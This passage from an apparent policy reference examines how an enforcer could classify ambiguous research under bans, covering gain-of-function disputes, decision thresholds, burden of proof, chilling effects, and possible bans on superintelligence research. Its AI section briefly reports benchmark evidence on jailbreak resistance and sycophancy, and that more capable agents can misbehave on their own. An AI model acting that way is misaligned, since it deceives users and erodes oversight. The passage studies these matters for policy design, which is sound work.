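The new policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October, to create the independent body and 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance, although another passage allows 180 days for the guidance. On *Immediate*, a page of regulatory updates that included a notice from 16 November, Harvard Medical School was still telling institutions to watch for the guidance. The guidance probably missed the shorter deadline, but a university's web page isn't conclusive evidence of that.

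The delay affects scientists whose projects are already on hold. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects stay paused until both the guidance and the independent body exist. By mid-November 2026, the 40 projects that NIH suspended in July 2025 had been on hold for about 16 months.

NIH compiled that list in a hurry. Its notice of 18 June 2025 gave grant holders until 30 June to review their own research, according to the University of Maine. Critics of gain-of-function research were among those who objected to the list. Britschgi reported that it included bacterial and fungal projects that posed little risk to the public and arguably fell outside the definition, but almost no work on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a prominent opponent of such research, said dozens of projects on SARS,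 MERS and bird flu viruses should have been included.

If Ebright was right, NIH made both kinds of error in one list. He blamed the officials in charge of virology, who he said had "simply nullified" the order by not reporting their projects. He had no direct proof of their motives, and officials applying a vague definition in twelve days could have produced much the same list without any sabotage.

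People who share a concern about safety also disagreed about the 2026 policy. NIH director Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, welcomed it as the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought the government intended it to discourage any research connected with infectious disease, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. Lipsitch, who had praised the clarity of the 2024 policy, was much less sure how officials would apply the new one.

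In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. One gap was that under the 2017 framework, funding agencies chose which of their own projects got the tougher review, and the review panel saw only a handful. A single body for all agencies is an improvement, though the funding agencies create it and still make the final decision.

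Some of the critics' earlier fears did not come true. In 2025 Ebright worried that the government would restrict research only in China and other countries of concern, but the policy also covers U.S. laboratories. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who briefly advised NIH, said officials had argued over whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. The final text gives agencies a faster review but does not let them skip it.

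### Four disputes about risky research

Experts can disagree about what an experiment will produce, or about whether a given product is covered by the definition. One way to tell these disputes apart is to imagine that everyone already has the results, which should settle a dispute about prediction but not one about the definition. The four best-known US cases involve both kinds of dispute, in different proportions.

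#### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Ron Fouchier, who needed a Dutch export licence for his bird flu study, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, in Wisconsin, both led teams that made viruses able to spread through the air between ferrets. Kawaoka's was a hybrid containing part of H5N1. In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, unanimously recommended that journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. In March 2012, after both teams had revised their papers, the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full, but only 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

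Both experiments plainly matched the Fink report's categories, so the definition caused little trouble. Board members had to predict whether viruses that spread among ferrets would also spread among people, whether somebody would misuse the papers, and whether health officials could use them to spot a dangerous strain early. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die, which made the forecast less alarming. But nobody can ethically test the virus on people, so the most important prediction, how it would behave in people, remained unsettled after the experiment was finished.

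Flu researchers voluntarily halted this kind of work for about a year, until January 2013 (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*). *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) described the rules that followed as a direct response to the controversy.

#### The 2014 funding pause

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. government stopped funding work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them. Francis Collins, then NIH director, later said that the pause initially affected 21 projects and that NIH let 10 of them resume before the pause ended in December 2017.

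Those ten were not necessarily mistakes, because an agency head could release a project that fitted the definition if it was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The release rate of nearly half therefore can't serve as an error rate, since it includes both misclassified projects and covered projects that officials decided to allow.

Part of the trouble was that the rule used harm to "mammals" as a substitute for harm to people, which made it too broad. Some MERS researchers wanted to develop mice that could catch the disease so that they could test treatments on them. A virus better adapted to mice is more harmful to a mammal, but it may be no more dangerous to people. Reviewers could therefore agree about how the experiment would turn out and still disagree about whether the government had meant to stop it.

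#### NIH-funded research in Wuhan

In 2014 NIH began funding EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the planned work on hybrid bat viruses fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that it did not, and the staff agreed on the condition that the researchers stop and tell NIH if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent virus.

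In a later experiment, mice infected with one hybrid became sicker than mice infected with the parent virus. Lawrence Tabak, a senior NIH official, told Congress in October 2021 that the result was unexpected and that EcoHealth had failed to report it promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018.

Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, then the head of the NIH institute that paid for the work, had argued that year over whether it was gain-of-function research. Fauci denied that NIH had ever funded such research in Wuhan. Each could point to an accepted meaning of the term. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* explained that gain of function broadly means any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, but that later US policies restricted the term to pathogens with pandemic potential. Tabak told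 a House panel in 2024 that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in the general sense, but not the kind its special rules covered.

The public argument was therefore mostly about the definition, so more data about the mice would not have ended it. NIH's 2016 decision did involve a prediction, and the mouse result counts against that prediction, though sicker mice don't show that people would have become sicker too. The condition NIH attached was the right kind of safeguard because it replaced a vague forecast with a measurement. It failed to settle the matter partly because NIH depended on the researchers to report the result.

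Whether these experiments caused the pandemic is a separate question, and *Science* described the viruses that the Wuhan researchers manipulated as only distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19. The political fight has continued anyway. On 29 July 2026, the day after the new policy came out, Fauci invoked the Fifth Amendment in response to dozens of questions at a Senate hearing, according to the Associated Press' *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026).

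If China were on the 2026 policy's list of countries of concern, officials would refuse a similar grant because of its location, without needing to forecast what the research would produce. That rule is easy to apply, but officials would still have to judge the experiment if a laboratory elsewhere proposed it.

#### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

In October 2022, Boston University researchers reported that they had combined the original Covid virus with the spike protein of the Omicron variant to learn which part of Omicron made it milder. The hybrid killed 80 percent of the laboratory mice infected with it. The original virus killed all the mice in its group, and Omicron killed none.

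The university argued that the researchers had made the original virus less dangerous, while critics answered that they had made Omicron far more dangerous. Everyone had the same three numbers, so the dispute was almost purely about the definition, and the answer depended on which parent virus was used as the baseline.

The first outcome listed in the 2026 policy is "enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent", but the policy doesn't identify "the" agent when an experiment combines two. Drafters could fix this in one sentence, for example by requiring a comparison with the most harmful parent, or with every parent if they wanted a stricter rule.

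A ban on AI capability research would also need a baseline. The neural network team halved its training cost relative to its earlier method. That saving was an advance for the whole field if nobody else knew how to achieve it, but if leading developers already trained at a quarter of the earlier method's cost, the team had only partly caught up with them.

The case also exposed a gap in oversight, because the university had approved the work locally and said that federal rules did not apply. Gillum and Vogel (2022) pointed out that US institutions have no standard procedures for internal biosafety review, so the government tends to investigate after an experiment has received press coverage. The 2026 policy narrows the gap by requiring institutions that take federal life-science money to check all their life-science research against its definitions, including privately funded work. They must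 report any of this research that is dangerous or potentially dangerous to their main funder every year.

### How often reviewers agree

The advisory board's 12 to 6 vote gives a rough measure of agreement on one hard case. Two of the 18 voters picked at random would have agreed about 53 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected if each had tossed a coin. The vote on Kawaoka's paper was unanimous. But members had discussed the papers together before voting, which usually brings opinions closer, and they were voting on publication rather than on whether the research fell under a ban.

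Research ethics provides a cleaner test of classification. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) reports how 43 US Veterans Affairs sites reviewed the same observational study of primary care under the same federal rules. One board exempted it, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. Two boards picked at random would have agreed about 56 percent of the time. The study was not especially dangerous, so high stakes can't explain the disagreement.

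Scientific merit seems to be even harder to agree on. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reports a simulation of NIH's process in which 43 experienced reviewers assessed 25 real applications. Two ratings of the same application were, on average, no more alike than ratings of two different applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, and the reviewers would probably have agreed more if some had been poor. Quality is also less well defined than whether a virus will spread more easily.

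Given these figures, it is risky to rely on a single reviewer for an ambiguous project, but the figures don't show why the reviewers differed. An enforcer could find out by giving several people the same files and asking each separately for the probability of each listed outcome and a classification. If the probabilities vary widely, the reviewers need better evidence or more relevant expertise. If the probabilities match but the classifications don't, the drafters need to rewrite the rule.

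An enforcer could best test its reviewers on old projects, because it could compare their forecasts with what happened. Agreement among reviewers is not enough to show that their forecasts are accurate, since reviewers with the same training can all make the same mistake. The test would also need to include projects that reviewers had cleared without much thought, or the enforcer would learn only how well people forecast the cases that already worried them.

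## Deciding when the answer is uncertain

After reading every file, a reviewer may still see a 5 percent chance that the ban covers a project. The enforcer then has to decide whether that is high enough to stop the work, which depends on how bad it would be to stop a permitted project or to allow a banned one.

### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that the ban covers the project, L the loss from a false clearance and C the loss from a false prohibition. If the enforcer clears the project, it loses L with probability p, so its expected loss is pL. If it prohibits the project, its expected loss is (1 − p)C. Prohibiting is the better choice when pL is larger than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

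p > C/(C + L)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If a false clearance is 99 times as bad, so that C = 1 and L = 99, the threshold falls to 1 percent. The enforcer would then stop a project with a 5 percent chance of being covered by the ban, even though 19 out of 20 projects like it fall outside the ban.

Referral often costs less than either guess. Let r be the cost of a fuller review, including the delay, and assume for now that the review always finds the truth. Referring a project then costs r whatever p is. Clearing is cheaper when pL is less than r, and prohibiting is cheaper when (1 − p)C is less than r, so the enforcer should:

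- clear the project if p is below r/L
- prohibit it if p is above 1 − r/C
- refer it if p is in between

With r = 0.1, the two thresholds are about 0.1 percent and 90 percent, so the 5 percent project gets a review. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived a similar pair of thresholds for doctors, who can leave a patient alone, order a test or start treatment.

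Real reviews make mistakes, which lowers the upper threshold far more than it raises the lower one. Suppose the review catches 90 percent of banned work and correctly clears 98 percent of the rest. The lower threshold rises only slightly, to 0.13 percent, but the upper one drops from 90 percent to about 8 percent. For example, if a project has a 50 percent chance of being banned, the review would wrongly clear it one time in 20, with a loss of 99 each time, so the expected loss is about 5. Prohibiting it without review has an expected loss of only 0.5. An enforcer with mediocre reviewers should therefore not let them clear projects that look likely to be banned.

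Reviewers should supply only p. Lawmakers should set L and C in advance for whole classes of project, because a reviewer who could set them case by case could justify any decision. Lawmakers can start with a threshold and consider what it implies. For example, a 1 percent threshold means that they would stop 99 permitted projects to stop one that is banned.

An enforcer would be wrong to expect much more precision than that. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a study of lie-detector tests for US security employees, advised against setting policy by this kind of calculation. Its committee saw no scientific basis for measuring staff morale and the chance of catching a spy on one numerical scale. There is likewise no scientific basis for measuring the loss of a vaccine study and the release of a pathogen on one scale.

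*The threshold model revisited* explains that the medical formula double-counts when doctors define a disease by the same outcomes that treatment should prevent. An enforcer could make a similar error if a ban covers only work that will cause a disaster. In that case, p is already the chance of the disaster, so L should be the full loss. Reducing L because the disaster is unlikely would count its low probability twice and clear too many projects.

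### Why most flagged projects are permitted

Suppose the enforcer screens 10,000 projects, 20 of which are banned, and the screen correctly classifies 95 percent of the banned projects and 95 percent of the permitted ones. It flags 19 of the 20 banned projects and 499 of the 9,980 permitted ones, so fewer than 4 percent of the flagged projects are banned. If the enforcer prohibited every flagged project, it would stop about 26 permitted projects for every banned one.

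Under the decision rule, the enforcer should refer the flagged projects instead, since their 4 percent chance of being banned lies between the two thresholds. It can clear the unflagged projects, which have about a one in 9,500 chance of being banned. The second review described above catches about 17 of the 19 banned projects that were flagged and wrongly stops about 10 of the 499 permitted ones. The enforcer then prohibits 27 projects, most of them correctly. Three banned projects get through, one because the screen missed it and two because the review cleared them.

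The table compares this with other policies, using the same losses as before and treating the screen as free:

| Policy | Banned projects cleared | Permitted projects stopped | Fuller reviews | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everything | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1,980 |
| Prohibit everything the screen flags | 1 | 499 | 0 | 598 |
| Review everything the screen flags | 2.9 | 10 | 518 | 349 |
| Review all 10,000 without a screen | 2 | 200 | 10,000 | 1,398 |

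The figures in the third row hold only if the screen and the review make unrelated mistakes. If the review covered all 9,980 permitted projects, it would wrongly stop about 200. When the mistakes are unrelated, the screen flags only about 10 of those 200. But if the same features mislead both, the screen could flag all 200, and the enforcer would then stop 200 permitted projects instead of 10. The enforcer would also catch 18 banned projects instead of 17, because the one that the screen missed would be one of the two that the review misses anyway.

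Reviewers who read the same summary or know the first verdict are likely to make the same mistakes. The National Research Council warned that showing examiners earlier verdicts will make them agree more often but will probably make the final decision less accurate. The second reviewer should work from the original files without being told why the project was flagged. Mixing in some unflagged projects would also help, because the reviewer could then infer less from being given a file.

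The same arithmetic has undermined polygraph screening of employees. In the council's example, which assumes better accuracy than polygraphs achieve in the field, testing 10,000 employees catches 16 of the 20 serious security violators but also flags about 1,600 innocent people. The council wanted agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. It was just as worried about the people who passed, because officials in several agencies believed that passing cleared someone of suspicion. Only 3 percent of 8,784 Defense Department tests had produced a significant response or substantive information, which suggested a threshold so lenient that most people who posed a serious threat would pass.

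Banned research can be similarly rare. In *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) found about 20,100 biomedical papers with "gain of function" in the title or abstract. Only 145 of them, or 0.7 percent, appeared to concern dangerous work, and 59 of those were reviews, commentaries or policy papers with no new experiments. Screening for that phrase would also miss a great deal. Of 62 other papers showing that genetic material from one microbe gave a different microbe some ability linked to disease, only a dozen used it. The share of dangerous work could be different among proposals than among published papers. A screen that correctly classified 95 percent of banned research and 95 percent of permitted research would be a considerable achievement.

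The enforcer also needs roughly accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of automated pattern recognition, found that the standard rule for withholding a decision is no longer the best when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, found that treating graded medical test results as a plain yes or no leads doctors to test too few patients. An enforcer that records only "flagged" or "not flagged" may likewise refer too few projects, so it should keep the graded score.

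### When one mistake could be a catastrophe

If a false clearance could kill millions of people, L may be so large that almost nothing qualifies for clearance. With L at a million and r still at 0.1, the enforcer could clear a project only if the chance that the ban covered it was below one in ten million, which is too small for any reviewer to estimate.

The result is even worse when reviewers make mistakes. A review that misses 10 percent of banned work would be too dangerous to rely on, so the enforcer would have to prohibit any project with more than about a one in 114,000 chance of being banned work. In the example above, that includes every project the screen did not flag. The objection to the rule is therefore that it bans the whole field if L is large enough.

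An enforcer could ignore probabilities below some minimum, such as one in 10,000. This is partly justified because reviewers can't tell one in 10,000 from one in a million. But small chances add up. Among 50,000 projects that each have a one in 10,000 chance of being banned, about five will be. A researcher could also divide a risky project until each piece fell below the minimum. A better rule would require the reviewer to describe a specific way the project, together with any related ones, could produce the banned result. This would exclude pure speculation without relying on probabilities that reviewers can't estimate, though it would miss results that no reviewer foresaw.

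An enforcer with limited staff has to choose which projects to review and what to do with the rest, whatever theory it follows. If the staff can review only 300 of the 518 flagged projects, they should take the ones where a review is likely to prevent the most loss. Clearing the other 218 would let through about eight banned projects, and prohibiting them would stop about 210 permitted ones. The enforcer can reasonably set review priorities based on capacity, but it shouldn't treat projects as safe because it lacks the staff to review them. Otherwise, a legislature that disliked the ban could weaken it by cutting the staff.

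The enforcer could also count only the harms named in its mandate. Almost any advance in computing might contribute to unemployment or a war, so an enforcer that included those harms in L could justify stopping nearly anything. Leaving them out is a strong protection against mandate creep, but it doesn't reduce L when the named harm is human extinction, as in the proposed bans on superintelligence.

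For those bans, false prohibitions can also contribute to a catastrophe. Suppose that wrongly clearing a project raises the chance of extinction by one in 1,000, while wrongly stopping a safety study raises it by one in 100,000. L is then 100 times C, and the threshold without referral is back near 1 percent, however bad extinction is. These figures are invented, and the true ratio might be far higher. But a huge L alone can't determine the threshold if C also includes some chance of extinction.

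A reversible hold stops the work for a limited time while somebody checks it, so it does much less harm than a prohibition if the project turns out to be permitted. A mistaken clearance usually can't be undone, so a short hold makes sense when the evidence against a project is thin but specific.

A hold loses its advantage if it goes on too long. If each month of delay adds a loss of 0.02 on the scale used here, a hold is as bad as a review after five months and as bad as a false prohibition after 50. The 2014 US pause on funding for some virus research was to last until the government adopted a new policy, a condition the scientists could do nothing to meet. A hold should instead have a fixed end date and lapse unless the enforcer gives a specific reason to extend it. It should also cover only the doubtful part of a project, if that part can be separated.

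If the enforcer set an end date for each hold and demanded specific evidence, most ordinary research would continue. Lawmakers would still have to choose a threshold for prohibiting projects that remain uncertain, and accept that some work they meant to ban will fall below it.

### Who should have to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In the decision rule, choosing a burden means choosing how much worse to count one error than the other. If the enforcer has to show that a project is more likely than not to be banned, the threshold is 50 percent and the two errors count equally. At a threshold of 90 percent, a false prohibition counts as nine times worse than a false clearance. At 1 percent, the researcher in effect has to show with 99 percent confidence that the ban doesn't apply.

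The precautionary argument is that researchers should bear the burden of proof, because they know the project best and gain from it, while strangers share the risk without having agreed to it. In December 2013, 56 scientists wrote to José Manuel Barroso, president of the European Commission, to ask for a risk-benefit analysis of gain-of-function research. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, they saw little evidence that such work provides critical information for evaluating drugs. If the benefits are doubtful and the harm could be irreversible, it seems reasonable to ask for proof before the experiment.

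Other scientists presume that research should be free from restrictions. Ron Fouchier and other researchers objected that restrictions on their work interfered with academic freedom. In *Virology under the Microscope*, a 2023 statement, a group of virologists complained that restrictions could weaken the response to new viral threats. The American Society for Microbiology made much the same complaint about the 2026 biology rules. A stronger argument is that researchers often can't prove that an experiment will produce nothing dangerous, so demanding that proof would stop permitted work as well as prohibited work.

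In *Burden of Proof*, Louis Kaplow (2011) argued that the best evidence threshold for penalising someone balances deterring harmful acts against chilling useful ones, and that this has almost nothing to do with whether guilt is more likely than not. People adjust their behaviour to the threshold before anyone judges them. A low threshold discourages banned projects, but it also discourages permitted ones when researchers fear being penalised by mistake.

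This exposes a weakness in the decision rule, which covers only the projects submitted to the enforcer. If cautious teams stop applying, the enforcer never sees the lost work, and its list of false prohibitions gets shorter while the actual loss grows. C therefore has to include permitted work that people abandon because of how the enforcer treats others.

An enforcer should also demand more supporting evidence after a random audit than after a credible report about a particular laboratory. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, found important differences between monitoring for harmful acts, investigating a known one and auditing acts at random. The National Research Council's polygraph figures show one reason to treat these differently. If a polygraph catches half of the people who lie, a failed test correctly identifies a guilty person 81 percent of the time in an investigation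 where half the suspects are guilty. In routine screening where one person in 1,000 is guilty, it does so only about one time in 250.

Dividing the burden of proof between the researcher and the enforcer would answer the best arguments on both sides. The researcher should have to describe the work fully, because nobody else can. The enforcer should have to give a specific reason for a hold. Before prohibiting the project, it should also have to show, after the review, that the probability exceeds a published threshold, which can be low when the possible harm is extreme. Punishing someone should require much stronger proof, since the enforcer can stop a dangerous project without sending anyone to prison.

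### What over-restriction costs

Most of the cost C may fall outside the rejected project, although estimates usually begin there. *Opportunity cost case studies BSAT regulations and DURC policies* (2018) proposed counting a biosecurity rule's direct costs, the indirect effects of those costs and the later consequences for defence against biological attack.

The best-known attempt to measure such harms is a 2010 study by Dias and colleagues in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They examined two US laws, from 2001 and 2002, that tightened control over dangerous microbes and toxins listed as "select agents". They compared papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus from before and after the laws, excluding reviews and other papers that the rules would not affect. They also matched the papers to funding records, used the unregulated bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* as a comparison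 and interviewed scientists by phone.

Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, reported the number of research papers per million dollars of funding:

| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, gave the same anthrax figures in The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. Costs also rose for *Klebsiella*, so dividing by that increase gives a fairer estimate. By that measure, the cost per paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

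Even those figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Funding surged after the anthrax letters of 2001, and extra money often produces fewer papers per dollar. Morse pointed out that the study did not separate out the cost of laboratory animals, the cost of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories or changes in the kind of research. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Morse had some reason to defend the select-agent programme, since he worked for the agency that helps run it and had co-chaired the committee that designed its first version, but these criticisms are sound.

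The study also found little sign that the field had shrunk. Annual publications increased markedly, more institutions took part, and new scientists began working on live pathogens, though many did not stay. Some international collaboration on anthrax declined. Interviewees mostly saw more collaboration overall but complained about paperwork and slow sample transfers. Because the rules controlled research rather than banning it, the study measures how much they slowed permitted work and can't show what a wrongly prohibited project would have been worth.

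Surveys suggest that scientists can support regulation and still fear breaking the rules. Morse cited a survey in which 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents. Social Science Space reported on another survey, of 198 scientists, in which 16 percent were moderately or highly stressed about injury or death from working with deadly pathogens, while nearly two-thirds felt that way about unwittingly breaking a rule.

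That fear can affect work that a rule doesn't formally cover. In early 2025, news organisations published lists of words, such as "diversity" and "climate crisis", that US agencies were using to flag research grants. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) compared economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026 at universities that rely more and less on federal money. After the lists appeared, papers from universities more reliant on federal money became 2.5 percentage points less likely to use a flagged word about gender, race or the environment, relative to papers from other US universities.

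The lists did not ban anything, and the government has no direct control over working papers. Yet the decline was similar when Rohner and colleagues excluded papers that acknowledged federal funding, which suggests self-censorship. About half of the decline came from papers mainly about those subjects, so some economists seem to have changed more than their wording. But the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the researchers classified each author only by their own university. They also found no clear fall in total output at the exposed universities. Pressure over political subjects may work differently from a safety rule, but an enforcer that screens proposals by keyword should expect people to avoid those words. This also makes the screen worse at finding banned work.

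The effects of investigating individuals seem to spread in a similar way. SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that after the National Institutes of Health investigated scientists' links with China, US researchers who had collaborated with Chinese colleagues published less, whether or not their work had NIH or Chinese funding. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) notes that publication records don't show partnerships that never formed, so they can miss part of any chilling effect. The records also can't separate the effect of security policy from other causes of a decline, such as China's growing ability to do research alone.

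These studies suggest that C should be larger than the value of the stopped project, but none gives a value that an enforcer could put straight into the decision rule. If each false prohibition leads two other teams to abandon equally valuable permitted projects, C rises from 1 to 3, and the prohibition threshold without referral rises from 1 percent to about 3 percent. But the enforcer should not count every abandoned project as a loss, because some would have been banned.

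## Applying the steps to ambiguous AI projects

To apply the decision rule, an enforcer must estimate how likely the ban is to cover a project. This is hard for AI research because a method that works on one task often works on others. Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper on translation. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the paper's experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which the researchers ran on one machine with eight chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would not monitor training runs below 250 times that amount, and it permits research on specific applications. An enforcer applying the agreement in 2017 would probably have cleared the Transformer as translation research.

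Nuclear censors had an easier job than AI inspectors do. *Restricting dangerous research*, an essay on earlier controls, points out that the censors could look for specific red flags, such as the exact critical mass of plutonium. An AI training method is a series of mathematical steps, and an inspector can't tell from the steps whether the inventor had translation or superintelligence in mind.

### Safety research and capability research overlap

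A stated safety aim doesn't help the enforcer much, because many safety tests mostly measure general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues scored 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and combined the results into one capability score per model. They then checked whether safety tests ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 100 percent means an identical ranking, zero means no relation, and a negative figure means more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

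| Safety test | What a model needs to do well | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Give answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Win users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resist tricks that get round its refusals | −31.4% |
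| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lack knowledge that could help with bioweapons | −87.5% |

The tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so by this measure ETHICS was as much a capability test as most of them. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined were closely tied to capability. They also found that plausible arguments poorly predicted which tests would overlap. For example, two ways of scoring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations with accuracy of 95.5 and 20.1 percent.

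Researchers have since repeated the exercise with newer models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 tests. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with capability than with one another. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they refuse harmless ones, were exceptions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety tests for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. In one test, models judge whether recorded actions were unsafe. Their overall accuracy rose with their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.71), but their success at recognising harmless actions barely did (0.16).

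Safety also does not reliably improve as models become more capable. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes preliminary evidence from several tests that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

These correlations show that better models often get higher safety scores, but the enforcer can't use them to classify a project because it needs to know whether a safety method makes a model better. It can test this more directly by training the same small model twice with the same amount of compute, once with the method and once without, and comparing general ability. The studies do give the enforcer a good reason to ignore the word "safety" in a proposal's title.

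### What a small experiment can show

Barnett, who works at MIRI, catalogued 36 innovations used in the pretraining of the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. He estimated how much computing each innovation's original experiments used. A limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would a limit on total operations equal to the number OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine took almost no operations, because they produced the same mathematical result more efficiently and needed only short tests.

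His figures omit failed experiments and later checks at larger scale, so the research as a whole cost more. But researchers who had to economise could probably have managed with less.

The Scher draft would allow up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, twice Barnett's limit, so an enforcer can't clear a project just because it is small. Holding every small project would be just as wrong, because although many successful innovations came from small experiments, most of these experiments surely lead nowhere. The enforcer should ask what the experiment changes. A study that alters how general-purpose models train, even one that uses few chips, needs a closer look than a study that measures a finished model.

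Several modest methods can also add up to a large saving in computing power. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with a Llama model that took 30.8 million hours on better chips and did not outperform it. That is about an elevenfold gap, though some people doubt DeepSeek's figure.

The saving measured in a small test can also be a poor guide to the saving at larger scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared the Transformer with an older design, the LSTM, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They estimated that an early Transformer would have a 352-fold advantage at 2023 training budgets. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between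 model size and data accounted for 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most other innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their benefit did not seem to grow with scale.

The 352-fold figure extrapolates far beyond the small networks that Gundlach and colleagues trained. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also gives a reason to doubt that the pattern always holds. Researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up at the time, and under a cap they would look for methods that work at smaller scales.

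The enforcer can't conclude from a modest saving in a small test that the saving would also be modest at a larger scale. A cap on computing power wouldn't necessarily stop developers from exploiting methods that help only at scale. The 2023 budget in the estimate was about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, far below the draft's prohibition at 10^24, so a developer could get most of the benefit from a run the draft allows with approval.

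Testing a method at two small sizes would help. Suppose it saves a factor of 2 at 10^18 operations and a factor of 3 at 10^20. If the saving keeps growing by half for every hundredfold increase, it will reach 6.75 at 10^24. If the saving is 2 at both sizes, it will probably stay near 2. The enforcer should run these small tests itself but no large ones, because a large test would complete the research that the ban might cover.

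### Benson-Tilsen's tests

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has asked what a policy against AGI research could look like, suggested several tests in response to the MIRI draft. He offered them as bad ideas that might prompt better ones:

- The researchers declare a specific task, such as predicting protein interactions. A task as broad as predicting text doesn't qualify.
- They disable parts of the system to show that it depends on knowledge of its own subject.
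- If other researchers can copy the system into a different field and it works well there, the ban covers it.
- The ban also covers it if a red team, meaning testers who try to misuse it, can get it to do certain listed things.
- The researchers explain why the work is promising, and their reasons have to be specific to the subject.

He also suggested banning searches through very rich spaces of possible algorithms.

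The declared task is easy to check, but the Transformer would have passed that check because translation is a specific task. The copying test would have caught it, because "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) reported that the design also worked for analysing sentence structure. Taken literally, though, the copying test would also ban linear regression, which works in nearly every field. The test therefore needs to require that the copied system beat the best published method in the new field. The red-team test is the most useful for finished systems, but it reveals little about a method that nobody has yet used to build one.

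Benson-Tilsen doubted that a good test would be enough. He argued that the category has to be politically acceptable and still capture most AGI research, and that a committee under pressure to permit more could easily pretend it had drawn a good boundary. He asked for examples of bodies that had worked out unclear policies well under such pressure. A co-author of the draft replied that they had no good answers yet about the details of Article VIII and might spend a couple of months on them.

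Which AI research to ban was still an open question in 2026. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) listed 28 ways to check compliance but left that question out of scope.

### Five projects

The projects below are hypothetical. No enforcer has ruled on anything like them, and the classifications are this reference's own. They use the Scher draft's ban on research that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence, along with two rulings invented here to make the ban usable. The first is that a method is material if it cuts the cost of training general-purpose models by a quarter or more, counting related findings together. The second is that the cut is measured against the best published method.

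#### An interpretability finding that cuts training cost

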